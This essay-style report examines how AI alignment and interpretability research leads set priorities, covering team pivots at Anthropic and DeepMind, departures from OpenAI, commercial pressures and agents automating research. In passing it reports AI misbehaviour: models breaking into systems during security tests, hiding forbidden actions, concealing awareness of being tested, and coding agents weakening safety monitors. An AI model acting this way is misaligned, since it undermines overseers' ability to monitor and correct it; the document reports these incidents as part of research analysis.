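In January 2024, Olah and four colleagues at Anthropic set out the interpretability team's priorities in light of its recent results with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders. In the same update, they wrote that the team had tried the method on tiny networks that recognise handwritten digits, which had been harder than they expected. The method picked out different ways of drawing each digit, but the researchers saw no clear sign that these were the network's "true features" rather than groups of similar pictures. They had the same trouble with language models.

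Anthropic's leadership strongly supported the research. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in a 2025 essay of the "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful.

On 3 December, Lindsey (2026) announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had moved away from its long-term plan to explain models completely. Over the previous year it had concentrated more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It had also begun to study how models think at a less detailed level.

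One of Lindsey's reasons is that reading what models write may be getting less useful for catching problems, so somebody has to check what happens inside them. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than an earlier model's.

Another reason is that AI systems have misbehaved in ways that need investigating. For example, Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests, and some AI systems have tried to hide forbidden actions. Investigators want to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted, and interpretability researchers are well suited to finding out.

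The team also had a promising new tool. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to describe activations in ordinary English, and another to rebuild the activations from the description alone. The pair is scored on how closely the rebuilt activations match the originals. The method is similar to a sparse autoencoder, except that the intermediate step is readable text instead of a list of numbers.

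The method helped Anthropic's staff find cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was in a test but did not mention it. AI agents that used the tool also did better at working out what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model. But the training rewards descriptions for helping to rebuild the activations, not directly for being true. The critic of pragmatic interpretability fears the tool may describe thoughts the model never had. Lindsey reports that tools of this kind now support monitors Anthropic runs in production, but are not yet reliable enough to be its main defence.

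Anthropic did not drop the old goal completely. In August 2026, Turner, Wu and Batson were still working on what they called the "ambitious hope" of reading a network like a computer program, in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. The model they studied had a single layer, far from a model like Claude. A team that keeps a few people on such questions while moving most of its effort elsewhere can return to them if the change of direction turns out to be a mistake.

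### Did results, judgement or the company drive the changes?

The two teams moved in similar directions but gave different main reasons. Nanda and colleagues mostly criticised their own past work, because they had spent months improving a number without knowing whether it mattered. Lindsey put more weight on new demands, since models had become harder to monitor and someone had to explain incidents. Both also thought complete explanations had proved very difficult, and both had recently gained something more useful to do. DeepMind's team could now study worrying behaviour in real models, and Anthropic's had a way to turn activations into text.

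Results mattered in both cases. DeepMind's team made a specific prediction about sparse autoencoders, tested it and found it was mostly wrong. This is much better evidence of a lead responding to data than a general statement that priorities have changed would be.

But the new direction depended on more than the data. It also depended on how much time Nanda and colleagues thought they had and how much they believed partial measures could achieve. Gao and Cammarata knew about the same disappointments and kept the ambitious goal, and Nanda and colleagues themselves wrote that they could not rule out that it would work with more time. A different lead might have responded to the failure of autoencoders by looking for another way to take networks apart.

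The agreement between the two leading teams is weaker confirmation than it may seem, because they did not reach their similar conclusions independently. Nanda's favourite example was an experiment by Lindsey's team, and Anthropic's researchers had a year to read the DeepMind statement before they published their own. People also move between the two companies, as Nanda did.

The companies' influence is the hardest to judge. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Nanda argued that safety research that does nothing to make models more useful is probably bad research, because a model that does what people want is a better product. He made an exception for work such as testing models for dangerous abilities. He also thought researchers should prefer work that helps safety more than it helps AI progress in general. A lead with these views will rarely clash with an employer over priorities, so it is hard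 to tell whether the employer has influenced those views.

Similarly, Anthropic needed to explain publicly why its models had broken into other people's systems, which was good for its reputation and also important for safety. An outsider could separate the two motives only by finding cases where they favoured different choices. The work on Claude Sonnet 4.5 is one such case, because it presented a perfect score as evidence of misbehaviour, which would not have helped sales. This suggests that commercial pressure did not decide everything, at least at Anthropic.

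Companies do not always prefer short-term work either. Amodei publicly backed the ambitious goal. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, Sam Altman took a particular interest in Cammarata's research when OpenAI discussed buying Goodfire or working with it.

Neither team has published the records that would answer the question, such as which projects the leads turned down, how the company divided its computing power, and whether anyone disagreed or left. Eight people signed the DeepMind statement, so Nanda was not acting alone, but some signatories may have persuaded him and others may have deferred to him. Both announcements also came after the change, when it is easy to remember a gradual and uncertain process as a clear decision.

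Leading a team at DeepMind may have improved Nanda's judgement by letting him see autoencoders disappoint on several different tasks. A researcher who had spent 2024 on a single autoencoder project could have blamed its failure on bad luck or a fault in the code. This is a guess, as Nanda has not said that this is why he changed his mind, but it fits the idea that managers learn from seeing more projects.

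### Leads who left

Jan Leike led OpenAI's Superalignment team with Ilya Sutskever, and the company had pledged 20% of its computing power to the team's work. When he resigned in May 2024, he wrote in a series of public posts that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power and that its research was becoming harder to do. He had also disagreed with the company's leaders about their priorities for some time. He then joined Anthropic to continue the same kind of research.

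A lead in that position may still have excellent research taste, but the team will increasingly work on problems it has enough computing power to study. Leike's account is one side of a dispute, but it does show that a team's lead may control much less of its direction than somebody who allocates computing power.

After Leike left, OpenAI put John Schulman, one of its founders, in charge of its alignment research. Less than three months later, Schulman announced that he was also going to Anthropic. He wrote that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and return to hands-on technical work, and that a lack of support for alignment research at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving.

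Nanda and Schulman both took over after someone else left. Nanda found that he enjoyed supervising people, while Schulman soon looked for a job with more technical work. Schulman had been senior at OpenAI for years, so his decision was probably not a reaction to that one appointment. He may also have had reasons he didn't mention, since people tend to be polite about former employers in public. His statement is one of the few in which a senior alignment researcher gives wanting hands-on work as a reason for leaving a leadership job.

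He left Anthropic after about six months and returned to leadership as chief scientist of Thinking Machines, a new company.

Paul Christiano also led alignment research at OpenAI, where he did much to develop the technique of training models on people's judgements of their answers. He left in January 2021 because he wanted to spend more time on theoretical questions, which were not an obvious fit for a company built around training large models. He then founded the Alignment Research Center.

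Christiano gave up one leadership job but kept his influence over research direction, because at his own organisation he could both do theory and decide what others worked on. He later ran AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute. *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026) introduces him as once again head of the Alignment Research Center and a new member of OpenAI's board.

Some leads step down for reasons unrelated to research, so their moves aren't evidence that managers miss doing it. Constantin (2026) reports in *Lilian Weng leaves Thinking Machines, rejoins OpenAI in days* that Weng, who had run safety work at OpenAI, left the leadership of Thinking Machines because of stress and illness. She returned to OpenAI to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

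It is hard to compare these researchers before and after a single promotion because they move back and forth between management and research. A lead who returns to experiments every few years may keep their knowledge current, which is also what DARPA hopes to achieve with its short terms. None of these researchers has published anything that shows whether their choice of problems got better or worse.

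### How closely should a lead follow the work?

Schulman has seen very different kinds of research manager succeed in different places. In a 2025 interview excerpted in *John Schulman*, he described some who write a lot of code, read all their team's code and give detailed technical comments, and others who leave people alone and act as "sounding boards".

The summary accompanying his remarks recommends close involvement for junior people and teams that know what they have to build, and more room for experienced researchers who are exploring. This rule is plausible, since a lead who corrects every experiment will tend to get the results they expected. It would also explain how Nanda can supervise many exploratory projects without reading much code. But many trainees are both inexperienced and exploring, and for them the two parts of the rule conflict.

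Schulman remembers that at early OpenAI, groups of one to three people followed their own taste. One of its larger efforts, Universe, collected video games and web tasks to train AI systems on. It failed, but he now thinks it was "a deeply correct idea, just a decade too early".

Leads who rely on quick tests will stop projects like Universe, and they will usually be right to, because an idea that cannot work yet takes up people who could be doing something else. Ethan Perez, who has led safety research teams at Anthropic, chooses projects in a way that has the same strength and weakness. In a 2024 interview, he said he sometimes starts with an important safety problem and looks for an experiment that would help, and at other times tries things out on models and follows up whatever looks surprising. Either way, he likes to build a quick version early and is willing to switch if the results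 are poor.

This is close to how Nanda's team divides its work into focused and exploratory projects. A quick version shows whether an idea works with today's models, which is most of what a lead needs to know when deciding how to spend the next three months. It doesn't show whether the idea would work with much more capable models. David Dalrymple's plans at ARIA changed because models improved faster than he had expected, and the experiment on Claude's awareness of tests became possible for the same reason. A lead who drops an idea because current models are too weak could therefore write down what would have to change, and try the idea again when it does.

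## Is the choice between directing and doing different in alignment?

Most of what makes it hard to choose between directing and doing alignment research also made the choice hard at Bell Labs, DARPA and drug companies. Alignment is a small, young field, and many of its researchers study products their employers sell, but other scientists have been in the same position. The clearest difference is that nobody can yet test whether a safety method will work on an AI system far more capable than people, so a research lead could be wrong for years without anyone being able to show it.

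### Can anyone tell whether a direction is right?

In other fields, people usually find out eventually that a choice was bad. The evidence may arrive late or be hard to interpret, but a drug that doesn't work will probably fail a trial.

Some alignment research is about as easy to check. For example, researchers can plant lies in a model's answers and count how many a detector catches. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith expects people to judge this kind of work about as well as they judge biology or computer science. He is more worried about questions that neither experiments nor mathematical proofs can do much to settle, because people have a worse record on those. One might be whether a method that keeps today's models honest would still work on a system that can outwit its testers.

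A commenter on the essay pointed out that companies can use revenue to check their progress in making AI more capable, but have only fallible human judgement to check alignment. They can also try again if a more capable model disappoints, whereas a failure of alignment might be permanent. Carlsmith basically agreed.

Others expect many chances to get alignment right. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks "we can fail at it many times and still be OK", because AI improves smoothly and no single new model will gain a decisive advantage. If he is right, research leads will learn from small failures where they went wrong, much as drug researchers learn from failed trials. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, however, argues that researchers have not yet run into the main reasons to expect models to develop the wrong goals. If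 so, their success so far is weak evidence about later systems.

Researchers can also be wrong about what their experiments measure. Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay had found published figures of roughly 1 and 10 milliseconds for how quickly the brain reabsorbs certain chemical signals. The commenter thought that one team had made a wrong assumption about what it was measuring, and that repeating both experiments would therefore only confirm both numbers. Every science has this problem, but it matters for the choice between directing and doing because a lead who no longer designs experiments may find such an assumption harder to spot.

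Weak checks also affect who becomes a lead. A third commenter argued that people with good judgement in biology or geology can eventually gather enough evidence to convince everyone else. Where no such evidence exists, people with poor judgement can rise and then hire others like themselves.

*The Field of AI Alignment*, a 2024 forum post by the researcher John Wentworth, describes two imaginary newcomers, Alice and Bob, who each spend a few months on a problem. Alice studies how to extract information that a model contains but does not output. She correctly concludes that she is making no progress and moves to another field. Bob studies whether people can supervise AI systems by having them debate each other. He produces a small but concrete result, so he continues and funders keep paying him. Wentworth concludes that most of a field can end up working on easy problems, whether or not they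 are the important ones. He does not discuss Bob's later career, but the same process could eventually make Bob a research lead.

When forum members reviewed the post a year later, one found the description insightful. Another replied that it is often sound to choose problems on which progress is possible, and that bad incentives produce a lot of poor work in many fields. Both points are fair, but most fields have more ways to find out later that Bob's problem was a dead end. Alignment therefore differs in lacking an agreed measure, but only for research that cannot be tested on today's models.

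### Should scarce senior researchers direct or do research?

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people work full-time on technical AI safety, up from 300 in 2022, and that the number grows by about 21% a year. At that rate, even if nobody left, about 44% of researchers would have joined in the past three years.

The total depends heavily on whom one counts. The estimate includes only 40 people at Anthropic and 30 at Google DeepMind, and one commenter suspected the true figure was 50% to 100% higher. Arb Research, which publishes a yearly review of the field, estimates that there are more than 500 people just among those who adjust models' behaviour after initial training.

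Experienced alignment researchers are scarce by any of these counts, but solid-state physics was also a small field when Mervin Kelly began hiring for it, so the difference is one of degree. Because the shortage makes both senior researchers' own research and their guidance of newcomers more valuable, it doesn't show whether they should direct.

An invented example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose a senior researcher's own work is worth 1 unit a year. Each member of the team produces work worth 0.4 units a year when working on a useful problem, and nothing otherwise. Left alone, team members spend 30% of their time on useful problems. A full-time lead raises this to 50%, and so adds

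0.4 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 0.08 units per person per year.

If directing adds 0.08 units of research per team member and the lead gives up 1 unit of their own research to do it, directing produces more than doing once the team has more than 12.5 people (1 ÷ 0.08). With a team of 20, directing adds 1.6 units.

Now suppose that after several years away from experiments, the lead's judgement has become so outdated that directing raises the useful share by only 8 percentage points, from 30% to 38%. The gain for the same team is

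20 × 0.4 × 0.08 = 0.64 units.

The lead would now contribute more by going back to research, assuming they could still do it as well as before.

Brian Tomasik, a former Microsoft employee, gives another reason directing may achieve less than it seems to. In an essay on management, he writes that he used to assume managing did more good than research because a manager influences many people. He later noticed that feedback achieves little when the recipient ignores it or when the manager mostly corrects facts and grammar. In the example, if half the team ignored the lead's advice, directing would be worthwhile only with a team of more than 25.

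Many leads could do some research and some directing. If directing half-time achieved three quarters of the gain from directing full-time, a lead with a team of ten would contribute 0.5 units from research and 0.6 from directing. The total of 1.1 is more than they would contribute from research alone (1) or directing alone (0.8). Working on experiments might also keep their judgement up to date, as long as they don't take the best problems for themselves, as William Shockley did.

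This arithmetic applies to any laboratory, but in alignment nobody can measure how much of a team's time goes on useful problems. When a sales manager gets worse, the monthly figures fall, but when the lead's contribution in the example falls from 1.6 units to 0.64, the team may still publish just as many papers.

It is also hard to know how well the team would do without a lead. Employers told MATS that a three-month fellowship project is often too short to distinguish people who can do independent research from those who do well only under close supervision.

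### Agendas that contradict one another

Alignment researchers disagree about assumptions as well as methods. According to Arb Research, people who adjust models' behaviour after initial training tend to assume that models will find it hard to deceive them and that things will go smoothly as models improve. Researchers who work on "AI control" instead start by assuming that a model is trying to sabotage its overseers, and look for ways to get useful work from it safely.

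Some problems also attract far more attention than others. *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* lists 24 research agendas that address the difficulty of specifying human values, but only six that address the worry that an AI pursuing a goal will have reasons to resist being switched off. These numbers don't show how many people work on each agenda or how good the work is, and the list of problems comes from one view of the field.

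Alignment researchers sometimes disagree about what would count as success, whereas the six rival teams that one DARPA manager funded presumably all knew what a working chip had to do. Other sciences have gone through periods of similar disagreement, so the difference is again one of degree. Promoting someone to lead an alignment team also means choosing a set of assumptions. A control researcher and someone who expects models to become more trustworthy could fund quite different proposals from the same ten, even if both have excellent research taste.

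### Employers who sell the systems under study

Research at Bell Labs closely resembled safety research inside an AI company, because its researchers also studied the system their owner sold. The engineer Clarence Hickman built an answering machine there that recorded messages magnetically. According to Smithsonian magazine's *How the Spread of the Answering Machine Got Put on Hold*, the machine answered calls to the laboratory for six months in 1934.

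The machine worked, but AT&T's managers did not want to sell it. *Better, Faster, Cheaper*, a 2004 law review article, reports that they feared people would use the telephone less if their calls might be recorded. Businesspeople might negotiate by other means, and customers might avoid discussing anything illegal or immoral. AT&T did not offer its customers an answering machine for another 17 years.

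Accounts differ on how far AT&T went. Wu, in *How Ma Bell Shelved the Future for 60 Years*, writes that the company ordered all research on magnetic storage to stop. Recording History's *AT&T’s Response* says that Bell Labs eventually found a small market for its tape recorders but let the technology languish. Wu argues more broadly that the laboratory's scientists were more or less free to follow their interests, except where these conflicted with AT&T's. Hickman could choose his problem and solve it, and the company intervened only when the result seemed to threaten its business.

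Drug companies can protect their products through the research questions they choose. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview of clinical trials in which most company-funded trials compared a drug with a placebo, another of the company's own drugs, or a different dose of the same drug. These trials don't show whether a rival's drug is better.

The pattern extends well beyond medicine. The University of Sydney (2018) announced a review of 36 studies on how companies influence research. Nineteen of the studies found that industry tends to favour questions about things it can sell. Companies' influence on universities is less clear. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some studies find commercial ties have skewed academic research, while others find no significant effect.

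Research by AI companies shows some signs of the same thing. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared papers on generative AI from five AI companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. They searched titles and abstracts for words linked to particular risks, and credited each institution in proportion to its share of the authors.

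| Papers mentioning | Companies | Universities |
|---|---|---|
| Medical settings | 9 | 53 |
| Misinformation | 8 | 53 |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction or cheating on tasks | 6 | 16 |
| Factual and coding errors | 24 | 28 |
| All generative AI papers | 1,527 | 3,578 |

Relative to their total output, the companies published about twice as much as the universities on factual and coding errors, which annoy paying customers, and about a third as much as the universities on misinformation, which mostly harms other people. One would expect this pattern if commercial interests influenced the choice of problems.

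But the evidence is limited. Together, the risky areas that Strauss and colleagues searched for account for 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers, which is a small difference. The companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety and reliability in general. Counting publications misses research that companies don't publish. Strauss and colleagues also think that both profit and concern about human extinction have shaped the companies' priorities.

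Strauss and colleagues complain that companies pay too much attention to speculative future dangers. Some alignment researchers have nearly the opposite complaint. In *What just happened?* (2026), Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, argues that alignment researchers at AI companies gradually shifted to product research while still calling it alignment.

Ngo's main example is training models on people's judgements of their answers. Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and others justified it as a first step towards supervising AI systems whose work people can't easily check. It also helped turn language models into usable chatbots. Ngo remembers John Schulman saying that a project to let a model search the web was alignment research, because a model that can look things up might be more honest. According to Ngo, ChatGPT later reused much of that project's code. He thinks researchers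 could easily justify such work because they could always imagine some future in which it would make AI safer.

Christiano has defended the research, arguing that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had only trained it on examples of good conversations. He also argues that holding the technique back would have led people to underestimate AI for longer, and that progress would then have been more sudden. Ngo replies that OpenAI's evaluators preferred a model trained on human feedback to one more than a hundred times larger. That is evidence that the technique made products better, but it does not show why anyone worked on it. A researcher could sincerely believe that a method was good for both safety and business, as Neel Nanda thinks good safety research usually is.

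A company can also influence research direction without putting pressure on anyone. Wentworth imagines a chief executive who consults two safety experts. One thinks alignment is so hard that the company should stop racing to build more powerful AI, and the other's views would allow it to continue. The company adopts the second expert's views. If a company promotes researchers in the same way, its research leads can be completely honest and still choose the problems the company prefers. The Indian laboratories changed direction partly because a new director general appointed only directors who shared his aims. Even the reviewer who disliked most of Wentworth's post agreed that AI companies have an incentive to think alignment is easy.

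*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that safety research will always struggle to compete inside a company with projects that more obviously make money. This pressure is common in industrial research, but two things make it harder to resist in alignment. First, the same result can often count as both a safety advance and a better product, so an outsider can't easily tell why a lead chose it. Second, Strauss and colleagues note that AI has no equivalent of the independent testing that makers of drugs, cars and aircraft face.

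### Short deadlines

Some alignment researchers have long believed they have little time. Ngo recalls Leike telling DeepMind's safety team in 2019 that AI as capable as people might be about six years away. Someone who believed this would have had little reason to begin a ten-year project like Kelly's work on solid-state physics.

Short deadlines make training other people less attractive. To continue the invented example, suppose that training a newcomer takes half a year of a senior researcher's work, or 0.5 units, and then adds 0.2 units a year to the newcomer's output. The added output takes two and a half years to make up for the lost work. A senior researcher who expects the important decisions to come within two years should do the research instead.

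Time pressure is common in research. DARPA gave some teams nine months to build working devices, and nearly all of Bell Labs' researchers switched to development during the Second World War. But alignment is a rare case because its researchers have to guess their deadline, which DARPA's teams knew, and many of them also think that missing it could be a disaster nobody can undo.

Ngo thinks fear of short deadlines makes people reason badly, and wants researchers to panic less and think more openly about what went wrong. If the deadline really is close, following this advice could waste the time that remains. Clinton Davisson's wartime research at Bell Labs gives the advice some support, because he stayed out of the rush to do it. A large laboratory could spare one researcher to work this way, but an alignment team of six might find it harder.

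### A small group whose approval matters

In a small field, a few senior people influence both what others work on and who gets a job. Employers told MATS that ordinary academic references have little value because "every professor says their students are brilliant". This helps explain why employers rely so heavily on researchers they trust. A junior researcher who disagrees with one of those researchers about which problems matter may therefore risk losing a reference.

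Ngo recently reread an old post about the alignment community's unwillingness to challenge powerful organisations, and discovered that he had strongly downvoted it. He thinks he did so because he was afraid of alienating OpenAI, which now horrifies him. His account can't show how common such fear is, but people seldom admit to it in public.

Funding is concentrated too. Coefficient Giving, a large funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, supports both MATS and Arb Research's review of the field. If its staff are wrong about which risks matter, the mistake could affect which researchers get trained, which projects get funded and how people describe the field.

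The funder did try to open its views to criticism. Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, describes the research team he led at Open Philanthropy while also writing his own research. The team wanted the funder's reasoning about AI set out so that a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the funder could follow it and either be persuaded or explain where it went wrong. A lead at a company could do something similar by writing down, at least for colleagues, why the team chose one problem over another.

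As another safeguard, Tomasik suggests that research managers avoid rewarding only people who share their approach, and that they sometimes give an employee time to try an idea that looks misguided, in case the manager is wrong.

None of this is unique to alignment. Department heads at Bell Labs favoured their own staff when they ranked researchers, and DARPA managers gave more money to places where they had worked. Alignment also has many employers. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* estimates that 67 technical organisations were active in 2025. But approval probably matters more in alignment than in most fields, because there is often no experiment that a researcher with an unpopular idea could use to prove the doubters wrong.

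### One idea or five?

If a few people's judgement carries so much weight, it matters whether they back one idea or several. Suppose a lead with good research taste picks one idea for five teams to work on, and is right half the time. If the teams chose for themselves, each would have only a 30% chance of being right because their taste is worse, but their mistakes would be independent. In either case, a team succeeds if its idea is right.

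| | One lead chooses for all | Five teams choose separately |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of successes | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Chance of at least one success | 50% | 83% |
| Chance that all five succeed | 50% | 0.2% |

The 83% comes from the chance that all five teams are wrong, which is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

The better arrangement depends on what alignment requires. If each success reduces the danger a little, the average number of successes matters most and the lead should choose. If one correct method would be enough, because every company could copy it, the teams should choose for themselves. If a safe system needs five parts that work together, somebody has to coordinate them.

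People disagree about this partly because they disagree about how hard alignment is, as in the dispute over Nanda's change of direction. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?*, a forum post from March 2026, considers whether an effort the size of the Apollo moon programme would be enough, or whether the problem is much harder. Another writer, discussing the field's size, contrasted Apollo's roughly 400,000 workers with the one person who discovered the law of gravitation, Newton. People who expect steady engineering to be enough will want coordination, while those who think a central idea is still missing will want as many independent attempts as possible. Wentworth is in the second group, and would like physicists to work on alignment in a community mostly separate from the existing one.

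The field as a whole currently looks more like the case where variety matters, because its agendas rest on assumptions that cannot all be true and a method that works in one place can spread to others. An individual company, however, has a model to release and can already use partial safeguards, so it has better reason to concentrate its people on a few problems.

The benefit of variety is smaller if the teams are less independent than they look. Suppose there is a 40% chance that all five teams share a mistaken assumption and fail together, and that otherwise each has a 50% chance of being right. Each team is still right 30% of the time, but the chance that at least one succeeds is 58%, compared with 83% if their results were independent. Alignment teams often share mentors and funders. Universities may not add much independence either, since *Brainrot* (2026) argues that academic AI research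 has moved in the same direction as research at companies, although its explanation relies largely on its authors' impressions.

Somebody also has to recognise the right idea. If people could not tell which of the five teams had succeeded and picked one team's method at random, they would get a working one only 30% of the time, and would do better to follow the lead. Better ways of checking results would therefore make variety more valuable.

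A lead can direct some teams and let others choose their own direction. In the original example, suppose the lead directs four of the five teams and lets the fifth choose for itself. The average number of successes falls only slightly, from 2.5 to 2.3, while the chance of at least one success rises from 50% to 65%. For this to work, the fifth team must be free to pursue an idea that the lead thinks is wrong, and someone other than the lead should judge how well the team does.

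## What changes when AI agents carry out the research?

AI agents are systems that can carry out long tasks by themselves, such as writing a program, running it and fixing errors. At OpenAI, agents now finish nearly half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Models have done much worse in tests of judging or planning safety research, so good human judgement may become more valuable. It is less clear whether agents will help leads keep that judgement up to date, or how newcomers will acquire it.

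### Every researcher becomes partly a manager

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a detector for hidden information still works when a model writes in French. Without agents, the researcher would translate the test questions, adapt the code, run the test and study the results. With an agent, the researcher can describe the experiment and come back to the results two hours later. But somebody still has to decide that French is worth testing, define what would count as success, and notice if the agent translated the questions too badly for the test to be valid.

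According to OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work*, people at the company used to ask its coding agent, Codex, for one answer at a time, and increasingly run several tasks at once. Managing those tasks is a research lead's work on a small scale. By June 2026, the heaviest 1% of users regularly generated more than 60 hours of agent work a day.

Agents don't need career advice or pay reviews, so supervising them involves little of what a people manager does. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated that people still set the company's research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue. This division of labour is close to what Lotte Bailyn recommended for junior scientists, who would get more freedom over methods than over problems. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what OpenAI's agents wrote, but a plan is much shorter than the code needed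 to carry it out, so that share would be small even if agents did a lot of planning.

Checking the work can take a lot of effort. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a set of mathematical results from an internal model in October. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Researchers also have to check that agents haven't done anything they shouldn't. That same month, OpenAI reported that two of its coding agents had weakened safeguards meant to flag problematic behaviour by AI.

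### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

OpenAI estimates agents' success from its researchers' everyday work. In the September report, it used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded, and grouped tasks by how long a person would probably have needed. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. That probably excludes much exploratory research, where it can take weeks to find out whether an experiment was useful.

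OpenAI updated its method for *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report with the same main title. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The success rate also depended heavily on the kind of task. Between August and mid-October, it was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing the code that runs finished models for users.

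OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed what they ask agents to do. That alone could raise the agents' success rate. In an invented example, agents succeed at 60% of routine tasks and 10% of unusual ones. If 26% of tasks are routine, the overall success rate is 23%. If researchers learn to hand over mostly routine work and that share rises to 72%, the same agents succeed 46% of the time. In reality the agents have improved too, but some of the rise in their success rate may come from people getting better at delegating.

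The median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October at OpenAI's list prices, 62% more than in September. The researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 a day. Over 21 working days, the median is about $50,000, while the research proposals that Baig and colleagues used as models for their test of research taste allowed $15,000 a month in computing costs for one or two people. OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, but a small alignment organisation may have to, so its researchers will probably have fewer agents to direct.

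OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up to keep their agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's staff or 30% of its computing power. These trades were hypothetical, and people may answer differently when they have to give up actual colleagues.

Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February, according to The Rundown AI. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad request under human supervision. In one case, Claude found the fault in a broken system, fixed it, tested the fix, and asked an engineer whether to deploy it. The estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings, and it doesn't mean that Claude chose 26% of the company's research problems.

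There is less evidence about alignment work. OpenAI's tally of contributions to safety and alignment rose 77% between January and September, but the company attributes this to new hires, people moving into safety work, and the aftermath of a security incident in July. *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* describes a team's work on a method for breaking neural networks into understandable parts. The team spends most of its time testing a version on tiny models, using graphs to work out what went wrong, and trying again. The writer, who is on the team, guesses that AI had recently made this process 1.5 to 2 times faster, and that better tools could make it three to five times faster even if the models stopped improving.

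### Africa's case for senior judgement

In March 2026, David Demitri Africa (2026), in *What Alignment Research Automation Should We Expect?*, argued that the main thing holding back alignment research is no longer carrying out experiments. It is turning vague worries into precise questions and deciding which questions matter. Africa expects AI to take over a task sooner if people can check the result cheaply, specify the task well and get feedback quickly. It also helps if there are plenty of examples to train on and the task doesn't combine many fields. This gives four kinds of work:

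| Kind of work | Example | Africa's forecast in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Carrying out a specified task | Running a standard set of tests on a new model | AI does nearly all of it within 6 to 12 months |
| Open-ended technical work | Designing a new test for flattery | AI may handle tasks of about a week by mid-2027 |
| Making a concern precise | Defining deception well enough to test for it | People get perhaps twice as fast, with no larger change within 18 months |
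| Strategic judgement | Deciding what the field should work on | Probably the last to be automated |

Africa's example of the second kind is Google DeepMind's research on having AI systems debate each other. It moved slowly, despite a strong team with access to AI tools, because many of the difficulties were hard to foresee. The evidence for the third kind is mostly that researchers on three of five agendas Africa considered say they haven't yet found the right precise questions. Africa knew of no good test of how well AI can find such questions.

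Africa argues that good judgement therefore becomes more valuable as experiments get faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, two to choose and define the question and eight to answer it. A researcher completes five projects in a 50-week year. If agents make answering the question four times faster, a project takes four weeks and the researcher completes 12.5 a year. Better judgement that raises the share of worthwhile questions from 40% to 50% then adds 1.25 worthwhile projects a year, up from 0.5.

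But making experiments easier to run can also make judgement less important. A team that can try all ten of its ideas doesn't need to pick the best one in advance, because it can see which one works. This is a realistic strategy for making models more capable, because researchers can score each attempt. *Can frontier models autocomplete safety research*, a forum post from July 2026, argues that it works much less well for safety, where researchers often disagree about what a good score would mean. A contributor to *Will we get automated alignment research* gives the same reason for expecting AI to speed up capabilities research first.

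So Africa's argument is strongest for alignment questions that experiments can't easily settle, but those are also the questions on which it is hardest to tell who has good judgement. For questions with a clear test, an organisation may do better to spend money on more experiments than on a more expensive lead, at least until it runs out of computing power.

Africa may have overestimated how quickly agents would handle routine work. Seven months after the forecast, OpenAI's agents still needed help with more than half of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours. But many of those tasks were probably less clearly specified than the ones Africa had in mind, and the forecast period runs until March 2027.

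Africa recommends that funders stop paying for people whose main job is to implement experiments and invest in researchers with good taste. Some of this advice is explicitly tentative. Africa also considers that taste may be only reasoning and search that people do by intuition, in which case AI might acquire it suddenly.

### Can models choose or plan safety research?

Baig and colleagues tested whether models could tell which of two safety proposals an experienced researcher had preferred. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, was right on 60% of 92 pairs. No other model did clearly better than chance. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers would score 77%, but people would do worse on closer decisions, because the study used pairs on which one researcher had a strong and confident preference.

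Fable 5 scored only 48% with little reasoning effort, which suggests that longer reasoning helps. Models often erred by giving a proposal credit for answering the question that prompted it, despite instructions not to focus on this. A research lead with the same habit would approve proposals that answer their question well even when the question is a poor one.

*Can frontier models autocomplete safety research* tested a later stage, planning the experiments that turn a first result into a convincing argument. The study took four recent alignment papers and hid everything except the main finding. Seven models each proposed up to 64 follow-up experiments per paper, and the researchers repeated this four times. One of them, Claude Opus 4.8, also judged which proposals matched the hidden experiments. A proposal counted as a match only if it changed the same thing in the same way. Opus 4.8 could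 have favoured its own proposals, but the researchers saw no sign that its scores were inflated.

| Paper | Hidden experiments | Found by at least one model | Average for Fable 5 | Average for Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Model Spec Midtraining* | 8 | 8 | 4.2 | 4.8 |
| *Prefill Awareness* | 12 | 10 | 6.0 | 7.0 |
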